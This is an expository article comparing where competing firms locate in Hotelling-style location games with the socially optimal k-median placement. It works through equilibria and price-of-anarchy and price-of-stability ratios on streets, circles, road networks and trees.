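# Competitive facility location compared with the socially optimal k-median placement

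## The location game, the planner's optimum and the ratios between them

Competitive facility location is the study of where rival firms put their shops, clinics or filling stations when each firm wants as many consumers as it can get. In the k-median problem, a single planner places k facilities to minimize the total distance consumers travel. The difference in total distance between the two outcomes is the extra travel that competition causes. Depending on the model, it ranges from zero to unbounded. In the simplest case, with two firms on a straight street, consumers travel exactly twice as far in total as they would under the planner's placement.

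Harold Hotelling (1929) made this comparison in *Stability in Competition*, which places two sellers of an identical good on a line, such as a main street or railroad, with buyers spread evenly along it. The buyers' total transport cost is smallest when the shops are a quarter of the way in from each end. Hotelling argued that profit-seeking sellers would crowd together instead, and counted this as a point for socialism over capitalism. He also let distance stand for the sweetness of cider or the position of a political party, and used the same reasoning to explain why competing products and party platforms are too much alike.

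In 1979, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that the crowding argument fails when sellers choose prices as well as locations, as they do in Hotelling's model. The argument holds for two firms when the price is fixed, and fixing the price also gives the simplest definitions.

### The game

In a location game, each of k firms picks one point in a market, and its payoff is the share of consumers who use its facility. The price is fixed and the same everywhere. *Location Games on Networks* (Fournier and Scarsini, 2018) suggests newsstands, pharmacies and franchised shops as rough examples. Every consumer buys the same amount from the nearest facility, however far away it is. Firms may choose any point, including the same point as a rival. The number of firms is fixed in advance, entry costs nothing, and every firm takes part.

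A facility's catchment is the set of consumers who are closer to it than to any other facility. (Geometers call this a Voronoi cell, so some computer scientists call the location game a Voronoi game.) On a street with facilities at two different points, the boundary between their catchments is halfway between the two points. Firms at the same point share its catchment equally.

On a street, that rule is enough because only one point can be equally far from two separate facilities. On a road network, a whole stretch of road can be equally far from both, so the model needs another rule. Fournier and Scarsini divide the consumers on such a stretch equally among the locations, then among the firms at each location. In one of their examples, two firms stand at one junction and five at another, and all the residents of one road are equally far from both junctions. Half of these residents go to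 each junction, so each of the two firms gets a quarter of them and each of the five gets a tenth. Splitting the residents equally among all seven firms would be just as natural, and would give each firm a seventh. The choice between these rules can change which moves benefit a firm.

An equilibrium, or pure Nash equilibrium in full, is a set of locations from which no firm can increase its share by moving while the others stay put. "Pure" means that each firm picks a definite point. In a mixed equilibrium, firms choose their locations at random, and no firm can increase its expected share by changing its probabilities while the others keep theirs.

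The terms "Hotelling-Downs game", "competitive facility location game" and "Voronoi game" often mean much the same thing. "Facility location game" is also used for a different problem, in which an authority places the facilities and consumers may misreport where they live.

### The planner's placement

The social cost of a placement is the total distance that consumers travel to the facilities they use. For a street of length 1 with one unit of consumers spread evenly along it, and facilities at x₁ to x_k, it is

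$$C(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\int_0^1 \min_i |x_i-y|\,dy .$$

The integral is over consumers' addresses y, and the minimum is the distance from y to the nearest facility. Because consumers have a total mass of one, the social cost is also the average distance travelled. The k-median placement, or planner's optimum, is the set of k locations that minimizes this cost.

The word "median" comes from the case of a single facility. If the facility moves a short step to the right, everyone on its left walks one step further and everyone on its right one step less, so the move reduces total travel as long as more people live on the right. Total travel is lowest when the two sides balance, at the median consumer. With several facilities, the same argument applies inside each catchment, so the planner can reduce travel by moving any facility that isn't at the median of the consumers it serves to that point.

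In an optimal placement, each facility stands at the median of its catchment, but a placement can meet this condition without being optimal. Suppose a road has towns of 1,000 people at kilometres 0 and 21 and a town of 2,000 at kilometre 10, and a planner has two facilities to place. With facilities at 10 and 21, the people at kilometre 0 travel 10 kilometres each, for a total of 10,000 person-kilometres. With facilities at 0 and 10, the people at kilometre 21 travel 11 kilometres each, for a total of 11,000. Both placements meet the condition, but only the first is optimal, so the planner also has to choose the right division into catchments.

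This complication disappears on the evenly populated street, where the median of a catchment is its midpoint. With its facility there, a catchment of length u has a total travel distance of u²/4. The catchments must add up to the whole street, and a sum of squares with a fixed total is least when the terms are equal. The planner therefore divides the street into k equal pieces and puts a facility in the middle of each, for a total travel distance of 1/(4k). *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament, 2026) uses the u²/4 bound in a more general model.

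### Two firms on one street

For two facilities, the planner chooses 1/4 and 3/4. Nobody lives more than a quarter of the street's length from a facility, and the social cost is 1/8. On a street one kilometre long, the average walk is 125 metres.

Two competing firms will not stay at 1/4 and 3/4. Each has half the market there, but the firm at 1/4 can move towards its rival and keep all the consumers behind it, because it is still the closer firm for them. If it moves to 0.70, the boundary shifts from 0.50 to 0.725 and the firm serves 72.5% of the street. The rival has the same incentive to move in the other direction.

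The only equilibrium has both firms at the centre. If the firms are at different points, the one on the left serves everyone up to the midpoint between them, so it can increase its share by moving slightly to the right. If they share a point away from the centre, each gets half the market, but a firm that moves slightly towards the longer side of the street captures nearly all of that side, which is more than half the market. If both are at 1/2, a firm that moves away by a distance d reduces its share from 1/2 to 1/2 − d/2, so neither firm gains by moving.

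With both shops at the centre, the social cost is 1/4. The average walk on the one-kilometre street is now 250 metres, and people at the ends walk 500. Hotelling's own arithmetic gives the same figures. The cost of a placement is half the sum of the squares of four distances, from each shop to its end of the street and to the boundary between the two shops' customers. At the optimum all four distances are 1/4, so the cost is 1/8. At the centre two are 1/2 and two are zero, so the cost is 1/4. The ratio of the cost at the centre to the optimum is 2 whatever the length of the street.

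A single facility at 1/2 would serve consumers exactly as well as the two firms do, because the second firm takes half the business without reducing the distance any consumer travels.

With both firms at the centre, everyone in the two outer quarters of the street walks a quarter of its length further than under the planner's placement. These people account for the whole increase of 1/8, because gains and losses cancel inside the middle half. The planner's placement minimises the total distance, but consumers between 3/8 and 5/8, a quarter of the street, would prefer the competitive outcome because they walk less.

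Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues (2018), in *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games*, retell the example with two bloggers, whose readers differ in the mix of news and articles they like. Both bloggers settle on the same middling mix, and the figures are again 1/8 and 1/4. The same authors also point out that, for any given placement, no way of assigning people to facilities beats sending each person to the nearest one. So consumers' choices are not to blame here. All of the waste lies in where the facilities are. (Once firms charge different prices, some buyers pass a nearer shop to reach a cheaper one, and Hotelling counted that as a separate waste.)

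### Medians and boundaries

To see why the firms and the planner disagree so sharply about the same small move, suppose the left-hand facility is at x, serves everyone from 0 to the boundary b, and moves a short distance e to the right.

For the planner, the x consumers to the facility's left walk e further and the b − x consumers to its right walk e less. Total travel therefore changes by e × (x − (b − x)), which is zero when x is the midpoint of the catchment. The boundary also shifts by e/2, so a few consumers change facility, but they live almost equally far from both and their walk hardly changes. To a first approximation, the planner can ignore this shift.

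A firm, by contrast, gains only the e/2 consumers who switch to it at the boundary. Changes in walking distance within its catchment don't affect its sales, because those consumers come anyway. A planner therefore puts each facility at the median of its catchment, while a firm considers only where the boundary falls. At equilibrium, the firm that serves the left half of the street stands at the right-hand edge of that half, although the median is at 1/4.

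The first steps away from the optimum raise the social cost only slightly. If the firm at 1/4 moves a tenth of the street toward the centre, its share rises from 50% to 55% and the social cost rises from 0.125 to 0.1325, about 6%. If the rival then takes a matching step, the shares return to 50% each and the social cost rises to 0.145. Each firm can still gain share by moving further in, and each further pair of steps raises the social cost by more than the last.

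All this assumes that consumers buy the same amount however far they are from a firm. Hotelling also considered the case where they buy less when the total price, including transport, is higher. A firm that moves towards its rival then loses some sales to the consumers it leaves behind, so it stops short of its rival's location. Hotelling still expected the two firms to be closer together than the public interest requires, because each has an incentive to compete for the consumers between them.

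Two firms at opposite ends of the street also impose a social cost of 1/4, the same as two firms side by side at the centre. Each firm is again at the edge of its catchment, this time the outer edge. A force that drives competitors apart can therefore cause as much unnecessary travel as one that draws them together, which matters for models with prices.

### Why efficiency means consumers' travel

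It might seem more natural to judge a game by how well its players do. In a location game with fixed prices that measure is useless. Every consumer buys from somebody, so the firms' shares always add up to the whole market, wherever the firms stand. Game theorists call such a game constant-sum. Four symmetrical placements make the point:

| Facilities at | Share of each firm | Social cost | Ratio to the optimum | Can a firm gain by moving? |
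|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 2 | Yes |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 1/2 | 0.145 | 1.16 | Yes |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 2 | No |

The firms' total payoff, shown in the second column, is the same for every placement. If efficiency meant that total, every placement would be efficient, as Fournier and Scarsini note, and a comparison with a planner would be uninformative. Consumers' spending on the good is also constant, since price and quantity are fixed. The social cost therefore counts only travel, because nothing else depends on the placement.

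The firms therefore gain nothing collectively from the waste. They would earn exactly as much at 1/4 and 3/4 as they do at the centre, but they would not stay at those locations because each could gain at the other's expense by moving.

In many games, a standard proof bounds the damage from self-interest by adding up what each player would get by switching to its part in the optimal plan. This works when the social cost is built from the players' own costs or payoffs. Here the players maximise their shares, while the benchmark is the total distance other people walk, and Fournier and Scarsini found no useful inequality to link the two. Results for location games mostly rely on the geometry of catchments instead.

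The measure is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "welfare". It takes the number of facilities as given and leaves out rents and building costs, so it cannot be used to decide whether a street should have one shop or two. It also gives every person's walking distance equal weight.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

A game may have many equilibria, some much worse for consumers than others, and this is why there is more than one ratio. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the planner's optimum:

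$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{\text{social cost of the worst equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible social cost}} .$$

The price of stability uses the cost of the best equilibrium as the numerator instead. Both ratios are at least 1, and the price of anarchy is at least as large as the price of stability. The social cost discrepancy divides the cost of the worst equilibrium by the cost of the best, without using the planner's optimum. It shows how much the social cost depends on which equilibrium the firms reach, but a value of 1 doesn't guarantee efficiency, since all the equilibria may be equally bad.

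The ratios come from computer science, where they were used to study internet traffic rather than shops. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance a network loses when its users act selfishly and don't coordinate. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. They used the worst equilibrium instead, to measure the loss when nobody steers users towards a good outcome. Their smallest example has two users, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. If each user picks a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy, but half the time both choose the same link. The busiest link then carries 1.5 units on average, whereas a coordinator would put one unit on each. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst ratio for two identical links with any number of users, and called this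 measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001.

Fournier and Scarsini credit the best-case ratio to Schulz and Stier Moses (2002), in *On the performance of user equilibrium in traffic networks*. Its present name, the price of stability, comes from Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They observed that users are often neither centrally controlled nor completely uncoordinated. Somebody proposes an arrangement, which each user can reject. The best equilibrium is then the best proposal that no user will abandon.

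The two ratios can differ widely. In an example from the same paper, adapted here to ten users, everyone needs to connect the same two points and can use either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs 10. The users of each link split its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switches alone to the cheap link also pays 1. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is ten times the minimum. The optimum, with all ten on the cheap link, is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 10 and the price of stability is 1.

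For facilities, the price of anarchy measures how badly consumers could fare if firms choose their own locations, and the price of stability measures how well they could fare if a licensing office suggested locations but could not enforce them. On the two-firm street, the office cannot improve the outcome because the only equilibrium has both firms at the centre, so both ratios equal 2 and the social cost discrepancy is 1. Other markets have several equilibria from which the office could choose. Some markets, including the same street with three firms, have no pure equilibrium, so the ratios are undefined unless one considers mixed equilibria.

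## Exact comparisons on a line, a circle and a road network

Two firms on a street both locate at the centre, but adding firms changes the pattern. Eaton and Lipsey (1975), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*, studied the same game with any number of firms. On an evenly populated street, three firms have no equilibrium, four or five have exactly one, and six or more have infinitely many. Economists call the crowding that Hotelling predicted "minimum differentiation". Eaton and Lipsey's 1972 working paper of the same title had already concluded that it occurs only with two firms. In larger markets, firms locate singly or in pairs along the whole street, and how far consumers travel depends on how many firms are paired.

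### Which placements are equilibria on a street

At equilibrium, the firm nearest each end of the street shares its location with another firm. If it stood alone, it would gain by moving inwards, as on the two-firm street. But no more than two firms can share a location. Suppose three do, and their joint catchment extends further to the left than to the right. Each firm serves a third of the catchment, which is at most two-thirds of the left part. A firm that moves slightly to the left takes nearly all of that part, so it gains.

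Three firms have no equilibrium because these requirements conflict. The leftmost firm would have to share a point with the middle firm, and so would the rightmost, which would put all three at one point.

For larger k, the distances between firms matter too. A lone firm with a neighbour on each side serves half the distance between those neighbours wherever it stands between them, because moving shifts both ends of its market by the same amount. A firm that moves into a gap of length g therefore serves g/2. At equilibrium, every firm must serve at least half the longest gap, since otherwise it would gain by moving there.

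Let a be the distance from the end of the street to the first pair of firms. The pair serves a length a on its outer side and half of the next gap on its inner side. If these lengths differed, the firm on the shorter side would gain by moving to the longer side, so the next gap must be 2a long and each firm in the pair serves a. The pair at the far end must also be a distance a from its end. Otherwise, a firm from the pair nearer its end would move to just outside the other pair.

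Hayashi and Tsuge (2019), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium of the Hotelling model*, proved that for k of at least 4, a placement is an equilibrium exactly when both ends look like this, no gap is longer than 2a, and any two adjacent gaps between firms add up to at least 2a. The gap between two paired firms counts as zero. The limit on single gaps ensures that no firm gains by moving into one, and the condition on adjacent gaps gives every lone firm a share of at least a.

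Hayashi and Tsuge correct Eaton and Lipsey, who thought their conditions for equilibrium were both necessary and sufficient. In the counterexample, eight firms stand in pairs at 1/10, 3/10, 7/10 and 9/10 of the street. This placement satisfies the conditions as Hayashi and Tsuge read them, but it is not an equilibrium, because either firm at 3/10 serves 15% of the market and would serve 20% if it moved to the centre. Hayashi and Tsuge also found some of the older paper's terms unclear, including "market", so part of the disagreement may be about definitions. The correction does not change the number of equilibria for each k.

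With four firms, the conditions require two firms at 1/4 and two at 3/4. With five, they require two at 1/6, two at 5/6 and one at the centre. The lone firm serves a third of the market, twice as much as any other, but a firm that leaves its pair to join it, or to stand anywhere between it and a pair, still serves one-sixth and gains nothing.

Six is the smallest number of firms with more than one equilibrium. Two firms are paired at a distance a from each end, and the two middle firms can be any distance apart from zero to 2a. When the middle firms are together, the three pairs are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. When they are 2a apart, the pairs are at 1/8 and 7/8 and the middle firms are at 3/8 and 5/8. Every intermediate placement is also an equilibrium, and consumers travel different distances in each.

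### How far the planner's placement is from stable

The planner puts k facilities at the midpoints of k equal pieces of the street, so each firm serves 1/k of the market. This placement cannot be an equilibrium because the two end firms stand alone. The end firm at 1/(2k) can move right next to its neighbour at 3/(2k) and serve nearly everyone between there and its end of the street, which raises its share by a factor approaching 1.5. With ten firms, its share rises from 10% to almost 15%. The firms in between cannot increase their share by moving.

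Feldotto, Lenzner and colleagues (2019), in *From Hotelling to Load Balancing*, found the same factor in a model where consumers also avoid busy facilities. As consumers care less about congestion, the factor by which a firm can gain by leaving the planner's placement approaches 1.5. They concluded that firms would stay where the planner put them only if they were willing to pass up large gains.

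The same approach measures how unstable three firms are. Feldotto and colleagues showed that in any placement of three firms on the plain street, at least one can multiply its share by 1.2808 or more by moving, and that some placement limits the largest gain to this factor. The firms in that placement are at about 0.281, 0.5 and 0.719. The outer firms serve 39% each and could have nearly 50% by moving next to the middle firm. The middle firm serves 22% and could have 28% by moving just outside either rival. Total travel is about 0.103, compared with a minimum of 1/12, or about 0.083, so consumers would travel 23% farther than necessary if the firms stayed there.

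Bhaskar and Pyne (2024), in *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line*, instead measured the gain as a share of the whole market. They allowed any distribution of consumers and required firms to choose different points, which could be arbitrarily close together. With three firms, one can always gain at least a twelfth of the market.

In the proof, ε is the most that any firm can gain by moving. The middle firm serves at most ε on its left, because otherwise the left-hand firm could move up to it, take all those consumers and gain more than ε. The same holds on the right, so the middle firm serves at most 2ε and could serve at most 3ε from any other location. It could move just outside either rival, so at most 3ε of the market lies beyond each of them. It could also move just inside either rival and take everyone from there to the midpoint between the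 two outer firms, so each of those stretches also holds at most 3ε. These four stretches make up the whole market, so 12ε is at least 1.

Bhaskar and Pyne proved that k firms can always be placed so that none can gain more than 1/(k+1) of the market by moving. The placement puts them at the points that divide consumers into k+1 equal groups. Bhaskar and Pyne describe the market as increasingly stable as k grows, but the possible gain remains large relative to a firm's own sales. The average firm's share is only 1/k, so a gain of 1/(k+1) could nearly double it.

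Equilibria can be calculated by hand on an evenly populated street, but an irregular one needs an algorithm. Bhaskar and Pyne (2026) give one in *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition*. It uses the fact that a placement is an equilibrium exactly when each firm is at the best available point between its neighbours and the smallest share held by any firm is at least as large as any share a newcomer could win in a gap. The algorithm works along the street, considering three neighbouring firms at a time and recording the smallest share and the best newcomer's share found so far.

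If there is a finite list of possible sites, the program determines whether an equilibrium exists, and finds one if so, in time polynomial in the number of sites and firms. If consumers live at whole-number addresses and firms can locate anywhere, there are infinitely many possible sites. Bhaskar and Pyne proved that if an equilibrium exists in this case, there is one in which every firm's location is close to a whole number and is a fraction with denominator 2ᵏ, so the program needs to search only finitely many sites. When both consumers and firms can be anywhere, the program finds only approximate equilibria. It returns just one equilibrium, not necessarily the best or worst for consumers, so it doesn't by itself give the price of anarchy.

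### The ratios on a street

The cost of any placement depends only on the lengths of its half-intervals, a term from Fournier and Scarsini. A half-interval is the stretch from a firm to the midpoint of the gap beside it, or to the end of the street if no firm lies further out. Consumers on a half-interval of length h travel h²/2 in total. On a street of length 1, k firms have 2k half-intervals, counting two of zero length between the firms of each pair, and

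$$C=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2k}h_i^2,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{2k}h_i=1 .$$

The planner makes all 2k lengths equal, which gives the minimum of 1/(4k). For equilibria, Fournier and Scarsini compare lists of lengths by majorisation, a way of ranking lists with the same total by how unequal they are. One list majorises another if its largest entry is at least as large, its two largest entries add up to at least as much, and so on. The more unequal list has at least as large a sum of squares, so the best equilibrium has the most equal lengths that equilibrium allows, and the worst has the most unequal.

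When k is at least 4, an equilibrium has a pair of firms near each end of the street, so at least four half-intervals have zero length. The k-median cost is therefore at least 1/(4(k − 2)), which is reached when the other 2k − 4 half-intervals are equal. This placement is an equilibrium, with the lone firms evenly spaced between the two pairs.

The worst equilibrium has half-intervals as long as possible. None can exceed 1/k, because the smallest firm serves at most 1/k of the market and would move into any larger opening. The most unequal list has k half-intervals of length 1/k and k of length zero, with a cost of 1/(2k). If k is even, k/2 evenly spaced pairs produce exactly this list. If k is odd, one firm has no partner, the longest half-interval is at most 1/(k+1), and the worst cost is 1/(2(k+1)). (Fournier and Scarsini print an extra factor of k in this last formula, but their own list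 of lengths gives the figure here.)

Dividing the cost of the best equilibrium by the planner's cost gives a price of stability of k/(k − 2) for k of at least 4. The price of anarchy, which uses the worst equilibrium, is 2 when k is even and 2k/(k+1) when k is odd and at least 5.

| Firms (k) | Planner's cost | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy | Social cost discrepancy |
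|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 1/12 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1/40 | 1/32 | 1/20 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.6 |

In each of these equilibria, the firms occupy exactly the points a planner would choose for fewer facilities. In the best equilibrium with k firms, they occupy the planner's sites for k − 2 facilities, with two firms at each of the two end sites. In the worst, for even k, they occupy the planner's sites for k/2 facilities, with two firms at every site. All the excess travel comes from this duplication. For example, four firms at 1/4 and 3/4 serve consumers exactly as well as two facilities at those points would.

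This also explains why the two ratios separate as k grows. The two wasted firms at the ends matter less as the number of firms increases, and the price of stability falls to 1.02 with a hundred firms. But the other firms can also pair up in equilibrium, because a firm in a row of evenly spaced pairs can't gain by leaving its partner. Ten firms cause between 25% and 100% more travel than necessary, depending on which equilibrium they reach. A licensing office that could only suggest locations would be useful here, although it couldn't help with two firms.

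### A circular market

A circular road has no ends, so no firm has to stand in a pair. Hayashi and Tsuge (2019), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium of the Hotelling model on a circle*, proved that a placement is an equilibrium exactly when any two adjacent gaps add up to at least the longest gap. A lone firm serves half the sum of the two gaps beside it and could win at most half the longest gap elsewhere, so under this condition it can't gain by moving. The gap between two paired firms is zero, so the gaps on both sides of the pair must each be as long as any on the circle.

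Two firms on a circle are in equilibrium wherever they stand, since each always serves half the market. Three firms are in equilibrium whenever no gap exceeds half the circle. (The paper lists only the placements with two firms at one point and the third opposite, but its own condition allows many more, including even spacing.)

Even spacing meets the condition for every k, because all the gaps are equal. It also minimises travel, which is then 1/(4k) on a circle of circumference 1. So the planner's placement is an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

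Competition doesn't guarantee this outcome. In Fournier and Scarsini's worst equilibrium for even k, the firms form k/2 evenly spaced pairs, which gives an average travel distance of 1/(2k) and a price of anarchy of 2. For odd k, one firm has no partner and the price of anarchy is 2k/(k+1), which is 1.5 for three firms and 1.67 for five. When k is even, every firm serves 1/k of the market in both the best and the worst equilibrium, so the firms have no reason to prefer either, though consumers travel twice as far in the worst.

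### Any road network

Real markets have junctions and side roads, so Fournier and Scarsini considered an arbitrary network of roads with consumers spread evenly along them. They proved that as k grows on a fixed network, the price of anarchy is at most a quantity that tends to 2, and the price of stability tends to 1. The proof for the price of anarchy combines an upper bound on travel at any equilibrium with a lower bound on travel under any placement.

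Let L be the total length of the roads. The firms' shares add up to L, so at least one firm serves no more than L/k. This firm will move if another location would give it a larger share, which limits how poorly the others can serve any part of the network.

When k is large enough, every junction has a firm in equilibrium. Suppose a junction where three or more roads meet were empty. If the nearest firm moved a short distance e towards it, the firm would lose e/2 on the road behind it and gain e/2 on each of the two or more other roads at the junction. The firm would therefore move, so the placement is not an equilibrium. Once every junction has a firm, each half-interval lies on a single road, as it does on a street.

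No half-interval can then be longer than L/k. If a half-interval of length h lies between two firms, the gap between them is 2h long, and a firm that enters it serves a length h. If the half-interval runs from a firm to a dead end, another firm can locate just beyond the first and serve nearly all of h. In either case, if h were greater than L/k, the firm with the smallest share would move.

The half-intervals add up to L, and none exceeds L/k. By majorisation, their squares have the largest sum when k of them have length L/k and the rest have length zero. So at any equilibrium

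$$C\le \frac12\,k\left(\frac{L}{k}\right)^2=\frac{L^2}{2k}.$$

For the other half of the proof, take the planner's optimum and add a free extra facility at every junction. This can only reduce travel, so the cost of the enlarged placement is a lower limit on the planner's cost. Each of the planner's k facilities accounts for two half-intervals, and each extra facility accounts for one on every road that meets its junction. Let J be the number of road-ends that meet at junctions, so that a crossroads contributes four. There are then 2k + J half-intervals, and their squares have the smallest sum when all are equal:

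$$C_{\text{planner}}\ge \frac12\,(2k+J)\left(\frac{L}{2k+J}\right)^2=\frac{L^2}{2(2k+J)}.$$

Dividing the limits gives

$$\text{price of anarchy}\le \frac{2k+J}{k}=2+\frac{J}{k}.$$

J is fixed for a given network, so the bound tends to 2 as k grows. With 100 firms on three roads that meet at one point, J is 3 and the bound is 2.03. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as on the street. At worst, an equilibrium has about k half-intervals of positive length, while the planner's placement has about 2k.

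One good equilibrium is enough to bound the price of stability, and Fournier and Scarsini construct one. They choose a length ξ and put as many firms at each junction as roads meet there. They then put pairs of firms near the ends of each road and space lone firms evenly along the rest. The gaps beside junctions and pairs are 2ξ long, and the others are between ξ and 2ξ. Every firm that shares a location serves exactly ξ and every lone firm serves at least ξ, while a newcomer to any gap would serve at most ξ, so no firm can gain by moving.

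A smaller ξ makes room for more firms, but the number can jump by several at once, for example when all the roads are equally long, so the construction would miss some values of k. Fournier and Scarsini therefore start with slightly too many firms and remove one from a pair on as many roads as necessary. The remaining firm in each of these pairs serves 2ξ, no gap changes length, and the placement is still an equilibrium. An earlier unpublished proof by Pálvölgyi lacked this step and so did not cover every large k.

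If the network has E roads, the construction works for every k from

$$3E+\sum_{\text{roads}}\left\lceil\frac{5\times\text{length of the road}}{\text{length of the shortest road}}\right\rceil$$

upwards, where the brackets mean rounding up. This threshold is sufficient but far from necessary. It equals 8 for a single street, which has an equilibrium for every k from 4. One very short road raises it sharply, because all the longer roads then count as many multiples of the shortest.

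The cost of this equilibrium is easy to bound. No half-interval is longer than ξ, so no consumer travels further than ξ, and total travel is at most Lξ/2. Counting the firms shows that ξ is at most L/(2k − 8E). (Fournier and Scarsini print 6E here, a slip that does not affect the limit.) Combining this with the lower limit on the planner's cost gives

$$\text{price of stability}\le\frac{2k+J}{2k-8E},$$

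which tends to 1. For 100 firms on three roads that meet at one point, the bound is about 1.15. The pairs and the crowded junctions waste firms in this equilibrium too, but their number depends on the network and not on k. With enough firms, almost all stand alone and evenly spaced.

### The star

The bound of 2 holds only in the limit. Fournier and Scarsini showed this with a star, a network of roads of length 1 that each run from a central junction to a dead end.

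On a star with three roads, nine firms have a single equilibrium. Three stand at the centre, and a pair stands two-thirds of the way along each road. All nine half-intervals of positive length are 1/3 long, and the cost is 0.5. A planner could put one facility at the centre, three on each of two roads and two on the third, evenly spaced along each road, for a cost of 1/7 + 1/10, or about 0.243. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 2.06. On a street, firms occupy half as many points as there are firms even in the worst equilibrium, but here nine firms occupy only four points, because two of the three at the centre are redundant.

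The same pattern works when the number of firms is 15, 21, 27 and so on, with more pairs on each road. The ratio exceeds 2 each time, but by a shrinking margin, and is at least 2.04 for 21 firms. In between, it falls below 2, as with 19 firms, where it is 13/7, or about 1.86. The price of anarchy on the star therefore crosses 2 infinitely often as k grows, and adding two firms can make the worst equilibrium less efficient relative to the optimum. Fournier and Scarsini also use the example to show that location games fall outside a class of facility games for which Vetta had proved a bound of 2.

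On a star with m roads, there is no equilibrium when the number of firms, k, is greater than m but less than 3m − 1. With 2 to m firms, all of them stand at the centre in equilibrium, because each serves at least as much as one whole road and would serve less than that if it moved out along one. If more than m firms all stood at the centre, each would serve less than one road, so one of them would leave to take nearly all of a road for itself. Once any firm stands away from the centre, an equilibrium needs a pair on every road, which takes 2m firms. If k is at least 2m but less than 3m − 1, at most m − 2 firms are left over. They would have to stand at the centre, and with so few there, a firm from one of the pairs would gain by moving. On three roads, two or three firms have an equilibrium, four to seven have none, and eight or more always have at least one.

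The gap can be much larger when there are few firms relative to the number of roads. Ten firms on a ten-road star have only one equilibrium, in which all of them locate at the centre and total travel is 5. A planner could leave one firm there and put the other nine on separate roads, two-thirds of the way out, which reduces total travel to 2. Both the price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore at least 2.5. When the numbers of firms and roads are equal, this lower bound approaches 3 as they grow. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the network and lets k increase.

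## Two firms on a graph: the equilibrium is often the best single location

When only two firms compete on a star, both locate at the centre, where a planner would also put a single facility. The best site for a single facility is called the 1-median, the k-median placement for k = 1. Gur, Saban and Stier-Moses (2011) showed in *The Competitive Facility Location Problem in a Duopoly* that two firms also choose a 1-median on many other graphs. Consumers then usually travel as far as they would with one well-placed facility, and further than they would under the 2-median, the planner's optimum for two facilities.

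In this model, consumers live only at the vertices of a graph, and firms can locate only there. Each vertex has a given amount of demand, and each edge has length 1. Consumers equally far from both firms split equally between them.

### Why two firms choose the 1-median of a tree

In any two-firm equilibrium, each firm has exactly half the market, because a firm with less could move to its rival's vertex and get half. If some other vertex beat a firm's location, the rival would move there and get more than half. Both firms must therefore be at vertices that Gur and colleagues call "winning strategies", where a firm gets at least half the demand wherever its rival goes. Any pair of winning vertices is an equilibrium, and if no vertex is winning, there is no equilibrium.

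A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so removing a vertex v splits the rest into separate branches. As on a street, moving a single facility one step from v into a branch reduces total travel only if that branch holds more than half the total demand. If the branch holds half or less, moving further into it doesn't help either, because everyone outside it travels the full extra distance. So v is a 1-median exactly when no branch holds more than half the demand.

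Now suppose both firms are at v. A firm that moves into a branch can win at most T, since everyone outside the branch is closer to v. If T is no more than W/2, the firm gains nothing by moving. Otherwise, it can take one step into the branch and win all of it. The firms and the single-facility planner therefore apply the same test. Gur and colleagues credit this result to Eiselt and Laporte in 1991.

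Firms and the planner disagree about separate facilities because a firm counts only the consumers at its boundary. When two firms share a site, the boundary is at that site, so the firms and the planner count the same people.

A tree has two 1-medians only if an edge divides the demand exactly in half. The 1-medians are then the two ends of that edge, and each firm can be at either one. If the firms are at different ends, consumers travel a little less than they would to one facility. When there is only one 1-median, both firms locate there, so the second firm saves nobody any travel.

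### What a well-placed second facility would save

On a path of six vertices, numbered 1 to 6, with one consumer at each, the 1-medians are vertices 3 and 4. If both firms settle at vertex 3, the consumers travel 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, a total of 9. A planner would use vertices 2 and 5, which leaves four consumers one step away, for a total of 4. The price of anarchy is therefore 9/4. The firms could also settle at 3 and 4, where total travel is 6, so the price of stability is 3/2.

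Gur and colleagues proved that 9/4 is the worst ratio for any path with equal demand at each vertex. The ratio is exactly 2 for most lengths, as on the continuous street. It is slightly higher when the number of vertices is 6, 10, 14 and so on. In those cases it falls from 9/4 with six vertices to 25/12, or about 2.08, with ten, and approaches 2 as the path gets longer.

Unequal demand can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Suppose two towns of 1,000 people are four kilometres apart, and one person lives at each kilometre between them. The 1-median is the middle house, and both firms locate there. Each townsperson travels two kilometres, and total travel is 4,002 person-kilometres. With a facility in each town, the total would be 4, about a thousandth as much. Larger towns would raise the ratio further, since the planner's total would stay at 4.

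The firms have very little reason to be in the middle, though. Each serves 1,001.5 people there on average, and a firm that moved to one of the towns would lose one customer. If the firms started in separate towns, neither could gain more than 1.5 customers by moving. The price of anarchy doesn't reflect how weak these incentives are.

Gur and colleagues show that the ratio has no bound on trees even when every vertex has equal demand. Their example joins two large stars by a long path. In a slightly simplified version, the two hubs are 2m steps apart and each has m² leaves, with one consumer at every vertex. By symmetry, both firms locate halfway along the path. The leaves are m + 1 steps away, and the total travel is

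$$2m^2(m+1)+m(m+1)=m(m+1)(2m+1).$$

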